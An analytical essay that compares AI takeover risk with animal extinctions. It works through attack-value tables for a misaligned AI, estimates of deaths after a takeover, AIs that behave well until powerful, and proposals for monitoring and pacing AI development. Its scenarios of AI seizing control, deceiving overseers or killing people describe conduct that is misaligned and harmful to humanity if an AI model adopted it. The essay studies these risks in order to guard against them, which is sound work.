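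*AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) describes a discussion in which Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil disagreed about how well AIs that far outnumbered and outthought people would treat them. They also disagreed about how much it matters that today's AI systems mostly seem nice.

### Does slow displacement make violence less necessary or just cheaper?

Peaceful displacement could make violent conflict either less or more likely. As AI systems gain resources, they have less left to win by force, and as people lose the ability to switch them off, the systems have less reason to strike first. But an attack also becomes more likely to succeed, and the systems would lose less in the fighting. The table shows how these effects might combine for a single AI system that cares only about its share of a pool of resources worth 100. The value of an attack is the chance of winning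 times 100, minus what the system would lose in the fighting.

| Stage | AI's share without fighting | Chance of winning | Cost of attack | Value of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 10 | 0.20 | 20 | 0 |
| Middle | 40 | 0.80 | 15 | 65 |
| Late | 95 | 0.99 | 5 | 94 |

The AI gains from attacking only in the middle stage, when its power has grown faster than its share. People could prevent an attack by giving it another 25, but that would be displacement under threat. In the late stage, the AI already has nearly everything and would lose slightly by fighting. But if its losses from an attack fell from 5 to 1, the attack would be worth 98, and the AI would again gain from attacking. Slow displacement doesn't guarantee safety at the end, and the outcome may depend on whether the AI would accept a small loss to leave people alone.

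The risk of violent conflict also depends on when people react. If they notice the danger early, they can ban the most dangerous uses of AI before any system is able to resist. If they notice around the middle stage, both sides have a real chance of winning, and the conflict could be severe. If they notice late, there may be only scattered resistance. In a 2021 interview on the AI risk podcast AXRP, Christiano described a world that had delegated its work to 100 billion AI workers. People would have no other way to get the work done, and the AI system could stop them from reversing the change.

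Humans, rather than AI systems, might start the violence. People who had lost their income could riot, and a government with automated police and soldiers could crush them without anyone refusing the order.

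## Why did some species survive human expansion, and would the same reasons protect people?

Many animals survived the spread of humans because they had lived alongside humans for a very long time, were useful to them, lived in places few people wanted, or had human protectors. People might survive the spread of powerful AI for similar reasons, but none of these reasons let the animals keep control of their own future.

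### Long exposure to humans

Africa still has elephants, rhinoceroses, hippopotamuses and giraffes, and lost a much smaller share of its large mammals than the Americas or Australia did. Paul Martin suggested in 1967 that African animals had survived because they evolved alongside humans. *The overkill model and its impact on environmental research* documents that some ecologists have cited Martin for this explanation. The idea fits the finding by Sandom and colleagues that losses were worst where modern humans were the first humans to arrive.

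But Africa had lost many of its largest plant-eating mammals much earlier. Arizona State University's *Human ancestors not to blame for extinctions of early giant African mammals* (2018) describes a study of these animals over the last 7 million years. Their diversity began to fall about 4.6 million years ago, well before any human ancestor had tools for hunting large prey. The extinction rate did not change significantly when larger-brained, tool-using species appeared. The study attributes the decline to falling carbon dioxide and the spread of grassland.

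Other researchers, writing for the World Economic Forum (2019), reply that the archaeological record is too poor to rule out early humans as a cause of the extinctions. *Homo erectus*, an early human species that appeared about 1.8 million years ago, could have driven species that were already declining to extinction. *Brain expansion in early hominins predicts carnivore extinctions in East Africa* also attributes the loss of large predators to early humans. Early humans probably stole the predators' kills at first, and later hunted the same prey.

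This dispute affects what Africa can show about long exposure to humans. If the animals adapted, exposure protected them. If early humans eliminated the vulnerable species, exposure was itself deadly. If the climate was responsible, Africa may have had fewer vulnerable species left when modern humans spread. *The late-Quaternary megafauna extinctions* treats early human pressure and climate as rival explanations for the older losses. Whatever protected the survivors is also failing now. For example, wariness of people with spears gives little protection against rifles or farms. *Disruption of trait-environment relationships in African megafauna occurred in the middle Pleistocene* notes that the world's remaining megafauna live mainly in Africa and Asia and are increasingly threatened.

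For people, the counterpart would be a slow introduction to AI. Each generation of systems would cause problems that people survived and responded to by writing laws and changing their habits. People can adapt this way within years, whereas elephants needed many generations to evolve. But exposure helps only if the newcomer changes slowly enough for others to adapt. Early humans made much the same kind of stone hand axe for over a million years, or roughly 40,000 elephant generations. AI developers can replace a model within months, before a legislature has finished debating the previous one.

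People might also learn the wrong lessons. African animals could adapt to hunters because hunters were dangerous from the start. If AI systems behaved well until they were powerful, as in Christiano's second story, people would learn from years of experience to trust them.

### Usefulness

The world has around 1.5 billion cattle, but their wild ancestor, the aurochs, died out in Poland in 1627. There are hundreds of millions of dogs, compared with hundreds of thousands of grey wolves. Being useful to people has therefore greatly helped a lineage multiply, but only if people could tame it and breed it to suit themselves.

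A large population doesn't show that its members live well. A chicken raised for meat usually lives about six weeks, and breeders have made it grow so fast that it may have trouble walking. The farmer decides when it hatches, what it eats and when it dies. If people stopped eating chicken, farmers would have little reason to breed more of these birds.

Usefulness now gives people some protection, because companies and governments need their work. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues in *But why would the AI kill us?* that this protection is temporary. Cattle are safe from replacement only because nobody yet knows how to turn the same materials into something people would rather have. If laboratories learn to grow meat cheaply, cattle numbers could collapse, as horse numbers did after engines arrived. A capable enough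 AI system might likewise learn to build workers that are better than people.

Trade would not necessarily save people either. Suppose that a person's work is worth $20 a day to an AI system, and that the land and energy supporting that person could run machines worth $50 a day. Both sides would gain more from trading than from leaving each other alone, but the AI system would gain another $30 a day by taking the land and energy. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, makes this point in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024). The usual arithmetic of comparative advantage assumes that everyone's labour continues to exist, so it can't show that a stronger party will prefer trading with a weaker one to taking its land. Yudkowsky gives the European treatment of Native Americans as an example.

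When a species survives because it is useful to people, people can also change it. They turned some wolves into dogs by breeding from the animals they preferred. In an online discussion of AI risk, one participant said that the wolves of 20,000 years ago would not have chosen this future for their descendants. AI systems that kept people for a purpose would similarly have a reason to favour those who served that purpose best.

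### Places that people did not want

Some animals survived for a while because people had not reached them or had little use for where they lived. Woolly mammoths lived on Wrangel Island, off Siberia, until about 4,000 years ago, thousands of years after they disappeared from the mainland. The large animals of the Antilles and the last mountain moa also outlived their relatives elsewhere, but only until people reached them.

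Remote communities might be the human equivalent of the species that survived human expansion. *Wouldn't AI takeover leave survivors?* reports that participants in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a forecasting exercise, often doubted that AI could kill everyone. Many people live in harsh and isolated places, where they might survive a nuclear or biological attack. An AI system might not bother to hunt them down unless they started to rebuild civilisation.

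People that nobody is hunting can still die from the side effects of what an AI system does elsewhere. Suppose that AI-run industry covers 0.1% of the Earth's land and doubles in area every year. After five years it covers about 3%, and people in a distant valley might see no sign of it. After nine years it covers half of the land, and within another year it reaches the valley. Waste heat or pollution could make the valley uninhabitable well before then.

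Some optimists point out that an AI system could leave the Earth alone and get its materials from asteroids. Soares replies that a system completely indifferent to life would also use the Earth's energy and materials whenever they were worth more than the resources needed to collect them. It could also kill everyone without touching the Earth, by surrounding the Sun with solar collectors.

Yudkowsky calculates how little a system of that kind would lose by leaving a gap for the Earth. The Earth blocks a disc of area πR², where R is its radius, and at the Earth's distance d the Sun's light spreads over a sphere of area 4πd². The Earth's share of the sunlight is therefore:

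R²/4d² = (6.4 × 10⁶)² / (4 × (1.5 × 10¹¹)²) ≈ 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰

That is slightly less than half a billionth. The same share of $170 billion, French businessman Bernard Arnault's fortune when Yudkowsky was writing, is about $77. Arnault would hardly miss $77, but he doesn't send it to everyone who could use it. Having to give up so little makes helping easy for someone who already wants to help, but it doesn't make anyone want to. So the size of the solar system doesn't protect people by itself.

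### Deliberate protection

People have often wanted to save animals, and have sometimes succeeded. Bolam, Mair and colleagues (2020), in *How many bird and mammal extinctions has recent conservation action prevented?*, estimated how many species would have died out in the wild between 1993 and 2020 if all conservation had stopped in 1993. They looked for endangered species that had fallen below 250 mature individuals at some point in those years, still faced threats and had received help. After specialists checked the information, 39 bird species and 21 mammal species remained on the list.

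A panel of 28 bird experts and 26 mammal experts then estimated the probability that each species would have died out without help. The experts answered separately, discussed the results and could revise their answers anonymously. Bolam and colleagues took the median estimate for each species, and included species with a median of at least 90% in their lower total and all those above 50% in their upper total. They also added to both totals nine species that had survived only in captivity at some time since 1993.

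By this method, conservation prevented 21 to 32 bird extinctions and 7 to 16 mammal extinctions. Ten bird species and five mammal species died out or probably did, so without conservation about three to four times as many would have gone extinct. The experts all co-wrote the paper, and nobody can observe what would have happened without conservation, so these figures are informed judgements. They may well be too low, since Bolam and colleagues considered only species close to extinction.

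Species saved from extinction do not always recover. Only 53% of the birds and 31% of the mammals had stable or growing populations. Four of the mammals still living in the wild, including the black-footed ferret and the vaquita (a small Mexican porpoise), had a median estimated probability of at least 90% that conservation had prevented their extinction. Yet by September 2018 only six vaquitas were known to remain, and conservation seemed to be slowing their decline without stopping it.

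In *The positive impact of conservation action*, Langhammer, Bull and colleagues (2024) asked more broadly how often conservation improves on doing nothing. Of 1,445 studies, they kept the 186 that compared change over time under conservation with the change observed or estimated without it. They counted each thing a study measured, such as the numbers of one species, as a separate trial, which gave 665 trials.

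| Result with conservation | Share of trials |
|---|---|
| Improved, and did better than without it | 45.4% |
| Declined, but more slowly than without it | 20.6% |
| No different | 1.8% |
| Improved, but less than without it | 11.6% |
| Declined, and did worse than without it | 20.6% |

Conservation therefore helped in two-thirds of the trials, but in nearly a third of those, it only slowed the decline. Some efforts failed by accident, as when herbicide meant for invasive plants in the United States also harmed native wildflowers. Controlling invasive and other troublesome species had the largest average effect, five times that of protected areas. The studies typically covered less than five years, and half came from Western Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand, so the success rate may differ over longer periods or elsewhere.

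Langhammer and colleagues conclude that conservation usually works but that the world does far too little of it. The world spends more than $121 billion a year on conservation, roughly a thousandth of its economic output, and biodiversity is still declining.

People could seek the same kind of protection from AI systems, or from whoever controls them. Unlike the vaquita, they can say what they want and try to build AI systems that care about them. But the animals' protection depended on how much people cared and how soon they acted. Every species that Bolam and colleagues counted as saved had at some point fallen below 250 mature individuals or disappeared from the wild. A rescue of humanity that began that late would come after nearly everyone had died.

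### Could AI spare people for almost nothing?

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, thinks AI systems might spare people because they would give up so little by doing so. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, he considers what would happen if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power. If they had no reason to keep people alive, he expects everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial growth. But sparing people would probably delay that growth by less than a month and use well under a billionth of the resources the AI systems could eventually reach. Even very slight concern for people could make that worthwhile.

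Humans show this kind of concern for other animals. Greenblatt has pointed out in online discussions that people spend more on monkeys than a billionth of the world's yearly output, which is about $100,000. Christiano made a similar argument in a reply to *But why would the AI kill us?*. He wrote that most societies would give up a trillionth of their resources, or about $100 a year for all of humanity, for a great many causes, including helping strangers and honouring gods they are fairly sure do not exist.

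Greenblatt puts the chance that AI systems would have at least a small motivation to spare people at about 85%, either because they cared or because others, such as aliens they met later, would reward them for it. He thinks there is a 20% chance that a small motivation would not be enough, which leaves 0.85 × 0.8, or about 70%. After adding other dangers, he arrives at these rough estimates, all of which assume that a takeover has happened:

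| Cause of death | Chance of human extinction | Other estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 15% | 25% chance that a large share of people die |
| AI systems that want to kill people or alter them drastically | 4% | 8% chance of many deaths |
| The takeover itself | 5% | About 25% of people die on average |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% of people die on average |

A small motivation to spare people might not protect them if the AI systems were impatient, never got round to a minor goal, or were racing one another. A few days' delay would matter very little to AI systems as a group, but it could determine which of them ended up with most of the resources. Christiano considers conflict between AI systems the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover.

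Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that people would welcome the form that an AI's slight concern for them would take. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they compare such concern with human conservation. Given the power, even many conservationists would change nature, for instance by removing the mosquitoes that kill children and the parasites that eat animals alive. An AI system that liked having humans around might likewise want to change them. It might also hold them to the values of the 2020s forever, or grant their wishes until somebody wished for everyone's destruction.

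Soares thinks that making an AI system care about people even a tiny bit, in a way that lasts as it grows more capable, is almost as hard as aligning it fully. Greenblatt thinks some respect for the wishes of existing beings could arise without much effort, as it did in humans. No AI system has yet had the power to remake the world, so nobody can check who is right.

Another objection is that slight concern doesn't automatically earn people a slight share of the resources. A shopper who likes peaches much more than apples may buy only peaches. Suppose that an AI system can reach G = 1 billion galaxies and that sparing people would cost it one of them. Let w be the value it places on human survival. Two possible ways for it to value outcomes are:

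value = G + w

value = ln(G) + w

With the first formula, the system spares people only if w is greater than 1, so it must value them more than an entire galaxy. With the second, each doubling of its resources is worth the same amount, so losing one galaxy in a billion lowers the value by only about 0.000000001, and the system spares people if w is any larger than that. Greenblatt accepts that a system of the first kind could let people die. But he thinks being willing to give up a small fraction of one's resources is a natural form of concern, since even people who try to do as much good as possible would probably not kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy.

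John Clark Levin, another critic of Greenblatt's estimates, expects a takeover to kill either relatively few people or everyone. He argues that people who learned the oceans were about to boil would fight back, and would either stop the AI system early or give it a reason to exterminate them. Levin estimates that a takeover would kill about 89% of people on average, compared with Greenblatt's 50%.

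The conservation record only partly supports Greenblatt. It shows that a species can survive because a more powerful one cares about it a little, as the ferrets did. But people spend about a thousandth of their output on conservation, a million times the share in Greenblatt's argument, and many protected species are still declining. So are most primates, despite the money spent on monkeys. An AI system with complete control might do better, because it would have only one species to look after and no poachers or farmers to contend with. The small share of resources needed to keep people alive is a good reason to doubt that a takeover would certainly kill everyone, but a much weaker reason to expect that most people would live.

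### Survival without control

Greenblatt expects a takeover to disempower people even if nobody dies. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* also distinguishes survival from control over the future. A sufficiently powerful AI civilisation could keep humanity alive, and even flourishing, with a small share of its resources, but humanity would have only what that civilisation chose to allocate.

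Freitas Groff (2023) reached a compatible result by a different method, estimating the danger from sets of past events that might resemble the arrival of AI more capable than humans. He estimated that AI's expected share of control over the world was far larger than the probability of human extinction. He calls the exercise rough and warns that it involves many subjective choices.

Keeping people alive would take a small and fairly predictable amount of an AI system's resources, but this reason to expect their survival cannot easily be extended to their keeping control. If people could decide what the system does, there would be no limit on what it could lose, because they might vote to halt its growth or switch it off. People have made the same distinction with animals, setting aside parks for elephants but keeping the power to move the boundaries.

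## How much can animal extinctions tell us about AI?

Animal extinctions show that a capable newcomer can wipe out other species without wishing them harm, and they give some idea of when this happens. They are much less useful for estimating how likely AI is to do the same to people. By the end of 2023, two researchers had published analyses that used extinctions as a reference class, a set of past cases for estimating how likely an outcome is in a new one. Jacob Steinhardt looked for what the cases have in common, while Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, estimated how often newcomers cause extinctions.

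### What dangerous newcomers have in common

*Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes* starts with human deaths rather than animal extinctions. Eleven events since 1500 each killed at least 1% of the world's population within ten years, about one every 50 years. All were wars, famines or epidemics. The frequency of events fell in proportion to their death toll, so one that kills 10% should happen about once in 500 years, which gives a 5% chance over 25 years. Steinhardt notes that many new technologies have appeared without causing a catastrophe on this scale, so AI's novelty alone is not enough reason to expect one.

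Animal extinctions add cases with no survivors. Steinhardt attributes most of them to natural disasters, climate changes, or the arrival of another species. Dangerous newcomers in general tend to meet the same two conditions as predators that exterminate their prey: their victims have had no chance to adapt to them, and they can reproduce without those victims.

AI has some of the same features. It can copy itself and adjust quickly to new data, and AI systems might learn to coordinate in groups far larger than the 150 or so people that humans evolved to live with. Steinhardt expected AI to add 10 percentage points to the 5% risk, but this is a personal judgement that doesn't follow from the extinctions.

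The two conditions are better at explaining past extinctions than at predicting new ones, because Steinhardt drew them from cases where the victims died out. Many newcomers meet both conditions and wipe out no species. Rats and cats on islands had plenty of other food and encountered birds that had never faced such predators. But Freitas-Groff, using a 2004 study of island birds, estimates that each extra species of introduced mammal predator raised a bird species' chance of extinction by only about 0.6 percentage points. Extra species of plant-eating mammals did not raise it.

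### From extinctions to a probability

Freitas-Groff begins with the damage humans have done, such as the loss of half of all megafauna species after people arrived. Other primates are also intelligent by animal standards, but he knows of no extinctions they caused. He therefore also divides each human figure by the number of great ape species (8) and by the number of primate species (about 450), which treats the newcomer as a typical great ape or primate. For genera, he divides by 4 and 72.

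| Share lost | Humans alone | Average great ape | Average primate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megafauna genera, after humans arrived | 67% | 17% | 0.9% |
| Megafauna species, after humans arrived | 50% | 6.3% | 0.1% |
| Large and medium-sized mammals, after humans arrived | 34% | 4.3% | 0.08% |
| All mammal species, projected over 100 years | 16% | 2.0% | 0.04% |

He adds the figures for introduced mammals and takes a weighted average, giving less weight to measures that largely repeat one another. He acknowledges that the weights are partly intuitive.

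Humans took tens of thousands of years to do this damage, so Freitas-Groff also estimates how much AI could do in fifty years. He combines two answers. If AI moved at the pace of a biological species, it would cause almost no extinctions in that time. If its pace depended on how much computation it performed, it could do all of the damage in fifty years, because it could perform more computation in that time than all the human brains that lived before those extinctions.

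Freitas-Groff estimates that a newly superior species eliminates an average of 6.7% of other species within fifty years. He uses this figure as one starting estimate of the chance that AI would drive humans extinct, although he gives 8.2% for the same average elsewhere in his document.

The type of average matters even more. He also reports a geometric mean, which multiplies the odds instead of adding the probabilities, so small estimates pull it down much further. The ordinary mean of 50% and 0.1% is 25%, while the geometric mean is about 3%. Across all the species estimates, the geometric mean is 0.5%, less than a tenth of the ordinary mean.

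Freitas-Groff then combines the species with other reference classes, including asteroid strikes, earlier inventions and faulty products. His estimates of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2070 range from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, and average about 0.03% or 4%, depending on the type of mean. He made these estimates in 2023 and calls them priors, or starting points that a forecaster should adjust using evidence about AI itself.

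### Is AI more likely to take control than to kill everyone?

Freitas-Groff's most surprising finding is that AI's expected share of the resources now available to people, about 16% to 26%, is much larger than the chance of human extinction. His figures for each reference class show that this result does not come from the animal cases. The table gives his ordinary means for the first fifty years.

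| Reference class | Chance of extinction | AI's share of resources |
|---|---|---|
| Newly superior species | 6.7% | 6.0% |
| Known threats, such as asteroids | 0.005% | Not estimated |
| Governments and companies | Not estimated | 20% |
| Earlier inventions | 3.9% | 14% |
| AI systems up to 2023 | 0.07% | 31% |
| Faulty products | 2.3% | Not estimated |
| All classes, weighted | 3.8% | 16% |

For species, the figures for extinction and share of resources are nearly the same. With geometric means, the extinction figure is actually about 37 times higher (0.5% against 0.014%). The overall gap appears because asteroids and similar threats lower the average for extinction, while governments, companies and automation raise the average for resources.

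These other classes provide little evidence about whether people would lose control. Companies hold more than half of the world's assets in Freitas-Groff's figures, but people own the companies. The 31% for AI comes from extrapolating estimates of how much work machines could do, and a machine such as a dishwasher can do work without controlling anything. The figure for inventions is the chance that a major invention transforms the world, not a share of resources. Freitas-Groff also points out that a "takeover" in his sense could be good for people.

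Two of the numbers also seem to be wrong. The 31% average is lower than 34%, the smallest estimate he lists for that class, which is impossible. The 26% at the top of his headline range is supposed to be a geometric mean of the four classes, whose own geometric means are 0.014%, 9%, 29% and 56%. Weighting them equally gives about 5%, and he gives species the most weight, which would lower the result further. Even 5% is far above 0.03%, the matching figure for extinction, so correcting the error wouldn't remove the gap. But the gap would still come from asteroids and automation, so it isn't evidence from animals that AI would spare people and take their resources.

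### One newcomer or 450?

Humans may have eliminated well over a hundred species of large mammal, but because one species caused all these extinctions, they amount to only one trial of what happens when a species as capable as humans appears. People also chose this example because of how it turned out. Klotz (2026), in *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, describes a related problem called "anthropocentric selection bias", in which an intelligent species judges success by the things that intelligence is good at.

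A formula that Freitas-Groff uses for inventions shows how much the choice of cases matters:

estimated probability = (s + ½) / (n + 1)

Here n is the number of past cases and s is the number in which the outcome happened. Adding ½ to s and 1 to n keeps the estimate from being exactly 0 or 1 when there are few cases. He counts nine kinds of earlier invention that might have seemed able to end humanity. None of them did, so the estimate for the next one is ½ / 10, or 5%.

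The same formula can estimate the chance that an intelligent newcomer causes a mass extinction, but the result depends on which species count as cases, even when the facts about extinction stay the same. The estimate is 75% (1½ / 2) if humans are the only case, 17% if they are one of eight great ape species, and 0.3% if they are one of 450 primate species.

AI that could outthink every human would be more like humans than like a typical monkey, which is a reason to prefer the smaller class. Freitas-Groff similarly argues that megafauna look like a special case because only humans caused losses on that scale, but humans are also the most intelligent species, so AI could be more dangerous to people than people have been to animals. However, the most relevant class then has only one member, and one case isn't enough to estimate a rate.

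Humans also differ from typical extinction victims. According to the research Klotz reviews, the most consistent advantage in surviving mass extinctions was a wide geographic range, and people live almost everywhere. Researchers have not established that modern humans caused the extinction of Neanderthals, who might seem a closer match to people than mammoths are.

### Does greater intelligence lead to dominance?

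The second species argument assumes that humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent. If intelligence generally led to dominance, we would expect the same pattern among other species. The LessWrong post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that chimpanzees live alongside leopards, which are less intelligent and sometimes kill them. Joe Carlsmith notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) that chimpanzees are much cleverer than mice but have never controlled what happens to mice. AI Impacts adds that elephants have not obviously dominated moths.

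A species doesn't need intelligence to eliminate others. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues give the example of the land plants that spread during the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago. The plants are thought to have helped cause the extinction of three-quarters of all species, many of them animals, by changing the atmosphere. The brown tree snake has also helped wipe out island birds, which nobody attributes to superior intelligence.

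Klotz goes further and doubts that general intelligence helps a species last. Horseshoe crabs have existed for about 450 million years and *Homo sapiens* for only 300,000. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, the animals that survived tended to be small, to eat many kinds of food, or to live in burrows or water. Klotz cites a study that found that mammals with larger brains face a greater risk of extinction because they breed slowly. But Steinhardt mentions another study in which more intelligent mammals were less likely to die out during the Ice Age extinctions.

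This is weak evidence against the second species argument, which is about the danger an intelligent species poses to other species, not whether intelligence protects the species that has it. Comparing horseshoe crabs with *Homo sapiens* is also unfair, because horseshoe crabs are a lineage of many species and *Homo sapiens* is one species.

A more serious objection is that humans gained their power by crossing a threshold. They learn from one another well enough to build up knowledge over generations, while most of what a chimpanzee works out is lost when it dies. One participant in *How smart are humans* argues that if the difference came mostly from a single step such as language, a further increase in intelligence might not produce another gap as large. People can already read, explain and pass on what they discover, so AI might be better at this without being as far ahead of people as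 people are of chimpanzees.

AI could cross other thresholds, though. A commenter on *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* points out that training a human expert takes 20 to 30 years, whereas an AI system could copy itself in seconds or minutes. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems no more capable than people could still outnumber people and control more resources. The threshold objection therefore refutes the general claim that the smarter species wins, but it doesn't show that AI would be safe.

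Yann LeCun, then Meta's head of AI, made a different objection. He argued that intelligence and dominance are independent, since the smartest people do not dominate the rest, and that AI would have no natural drive to dominate. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans* replies that even animals often dominate others as a means to something else, such as a larger share of food. The people who built San Francisco had no drive to dominate the butterflies they displaced. LeCun's objection is therefore a reason to doubt that AI would be hostile, but not that it could displace people.

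### How AI differs from a new species

Mammoths had no influence over how humans evolved, but people choose the data and methods used to train AI, and they can test and change a system before releasing it. AI systems also have human owners, who can switch them off. Carlsmith lists human control over the design process as a reason for caution about the comparison. But he adds that AI systems could run on warehouse-sized computers, while a brain has to fit inside a skull, and that software is much easier to edit or duplicate than a brain.

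Training may also give us less reason to expect kindness from AI than from people. Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, an online supplement to their book, that evolution had to build the human brain from about 750 megabytes of DNA. That was too little to store a complete guide to seeming trustworthy, so genes that made people really care about their friends were a simpler solution. Training directly adjusts billions of numbers inside an AI system and can store vast numbers of conversational patterns, so the system might learn to sound friendly without caring about anyone. Although Yudkowsky and Soares are among the people most worried about AI, they caution against loose comparisons with biology in general.

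Hendrycks, who expects natural selection to shape AI systems too, adds that competition would remove some strange goals. An AI system whose only goal was to make paperclips, a standard example in the field, would do badly against rivals that did not spend effort on them. But companies and their customers do much of the selecting, so the process is more like dog breeding than evolution in the wild. Which AI systems spread will depend partly on what people buy and what the law allows.

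The largest difference is that AI depends on people for its electricity, chips and buildings, so a superintelligent system would have good reason to keep people alive. Richards and colleagues say that one species eliminates another by competing for resources, hunting it, or changing its environment, and that AI does none of these. Their claim about competition has weakened since 2023, because data centres have begun to raise household electricity prices. But AI still doesn't meet Steinhardt's condition that a dangerous newcomer can reproduce without its victims.

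Estimates differ on how long AI will need humans. In January 2026, Cotra described a "self-sufficient" AI population as one that could keep making more copies of itself if every human suddenly died. Robots would have to run power stations, mine quartz, turn it into silicon, make chips and repair one another. She thought such a population was more likely than not within ten years. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee puts the chance at less than 10% within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years.

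Much of their disagreement is about robots. Lee thinks today's humanoid robots have poor hands and break down too often, while Cotra thinks they mainly lack a good enough mind. Lee also points out that workers in chip factories know many things that nobody has written down. Cotra expects companies to train AI on this knowledge because automating the work would be profitable. AI Impacts' *A TAI which kills all humans might* (TAI is transformative AI) adds that a system would have to test whether it could run its whole supply chain before killing the people who run it now. Otherwise, it would be risking its own survival by relying on skills it had never used.

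AI's dependence on people protects them from extinction much better than from losing control. Farmers depend on their cattle, but that gives the cattle no say in how the farm is run. Cotra thinks AI systems could take over while they still needed humans for physical work. Lee can imagine a society in which AI makes all the important decisions and tens of millions of people wear cameras and take instructions through earpieces, though he hopes people would refuse. He thinks this could become possible a decade or more before robots could replace those people.

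People can also see a danger coming and pass laws, which no animal could do. Richards and colleagues argue that automating mines, shipping, power stations and chip factories would take a long time, and that each step would give people a chance to intervene. But Cotra expects AI companies and chipmakers to race through those steps because automation would make production faster and cheaper.

### What can we still infer?

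None of these objections rules out harm without hostility. A single clear case, such as the extinction of the Xerces blue, refutes the claim that only a hostile newcomer can destroy the incumbents. It doesn't matter how rare such cases are, why people chose the example, or whether the newcomer was intelligent.

The record also gives some support to the idea that certain conditions make harm more likely. Freitas-Groff cites losses of 62–80% of megafauna in the Americas and Australia, where humans arrived suddenly, and 11–26% in Africa and Eurasia, where animals had long lived alongside humans or their relatives. This comparison avoids part of the selection problem because humans were present in every case and only the animals' experience of them differed. It still isn't conclusive, since Africa may have lost its most vulnerable species earlier. The case that harm is more likely when the newcomer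 doesn't need the incumbents is stronger, because it rests on a mechanism as well as on examples. Any newcomer that needs the incumbents, whether a virus, a hunter or a data centre, loses something when they disappear.

A probability is much harder to justify. Suppose two forecasters agree on every fact about AI and agree that those facts multiply the odds of extinction by ten. One starts from the share of megafauna species that humans eliminated, 50%, and ends up at 91%. The other starts from the same losses averaged over all primates, 0.1%, and ends up at about 1%. They differ only because one compared AI to humans and the other compared it to the average primate, and they could not learn which comparison to use by studying extinct animals further.

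## What warning signs and safeguards follow from each pattern?

Animal extinctions suggest what to watch for, but they are a poor guide to how likely AI is to harm people. The table lists four ways animals were displaced and, for each, the early sign and main safeguard if AI displaced people in the same way.

| Pattern | Early sign | What to measure | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Overhunting**, as with the moa | Losses come faster than people can make them good | The speed of AI progress, and the speed at which people can check and correct it | A limit on the rate |
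| **Habitat loss**, as with the Xerces blue | The human share of income, energy, land or decisions falls | Those shares, and whether people could still reverse the fall | Resources and rights reserved for people |
| **A newcomer and an outside shock**, as perhaps with the mammoths | In a crisis, people hand decisions to AI and don't take them back | How long essential services could run without AI | Spare capacity |
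| **Hostility**, as with the thylacine | AI systems work against people when they think nobody is watching | Motives, through tests and monitoring | Withholding or withdrawing the systems |

### Losses that outrun recovery

A slowdown in hunting saves a species only if it brings losses below the rate of recovery. In the earlier example, a species that could grow by 5% a year died out after about 740 years when hunters killed 6% of it each year. Cutting the kill to 5.5% would only postpone the extinction to about 1,360 years, while cutting it to 3% would prevent it.

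For AI, recovery means finding and fixing what goes wrong. Sienicki and Sienicki describe a "capability–control gap":

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the relevant capabilities of AI systems, and C_control for people's ability to understand, monitor and interrupt those systems. The gap between them widens whenever capability grows faster than control. Nobody has a common unit for the two, so the formula can't be used to tell whether a widening gap is still safe or a constant one is already unsafe.

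Researchers have begun to measure the two speeds. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier (Chan and Huamani, 2026, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*). METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). But the estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included.

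Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. In a companion report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that its July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thinks they may already have crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. If so, even a company with full access to its own data can miss a warning sign.

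In August 2026, Anthropic's AI agents made more than a billion decisions, and an automated monitor blocked about 1 in 47,000 of them, according to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). A second automated system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week, of which about 50 reached a human reviewer. Most flagged transcripts may be harmless, but people now rely on software to choose the 1 in 2,000 of them that they read. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reported that human review of code had also become a bottleneck at the company, which is a sign to expect if AI work is outgrowing people's ability to check it.

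### Proposals to pace AI development

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies should improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing harm can keep up. Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he outlined a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, independent evaluators inside AI companies, a speed limit on AI that builds AI, and slower progress at the frontier generally.

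Under the speed limit, a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Suppose AI halves the time each generation of models takes, from 180 days to 90, then 45, and so on. Without a limit, the first five generations would take 349 days and the next five only another 11. If the company had to wait 75 days after each generation, it could never finish more than five in a year, however fast its AI researchers became.

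The main drawback is a delay in whatever good the next models would do. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, so by that estimate a long delay would mean more deaths. He opposes a full pause, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

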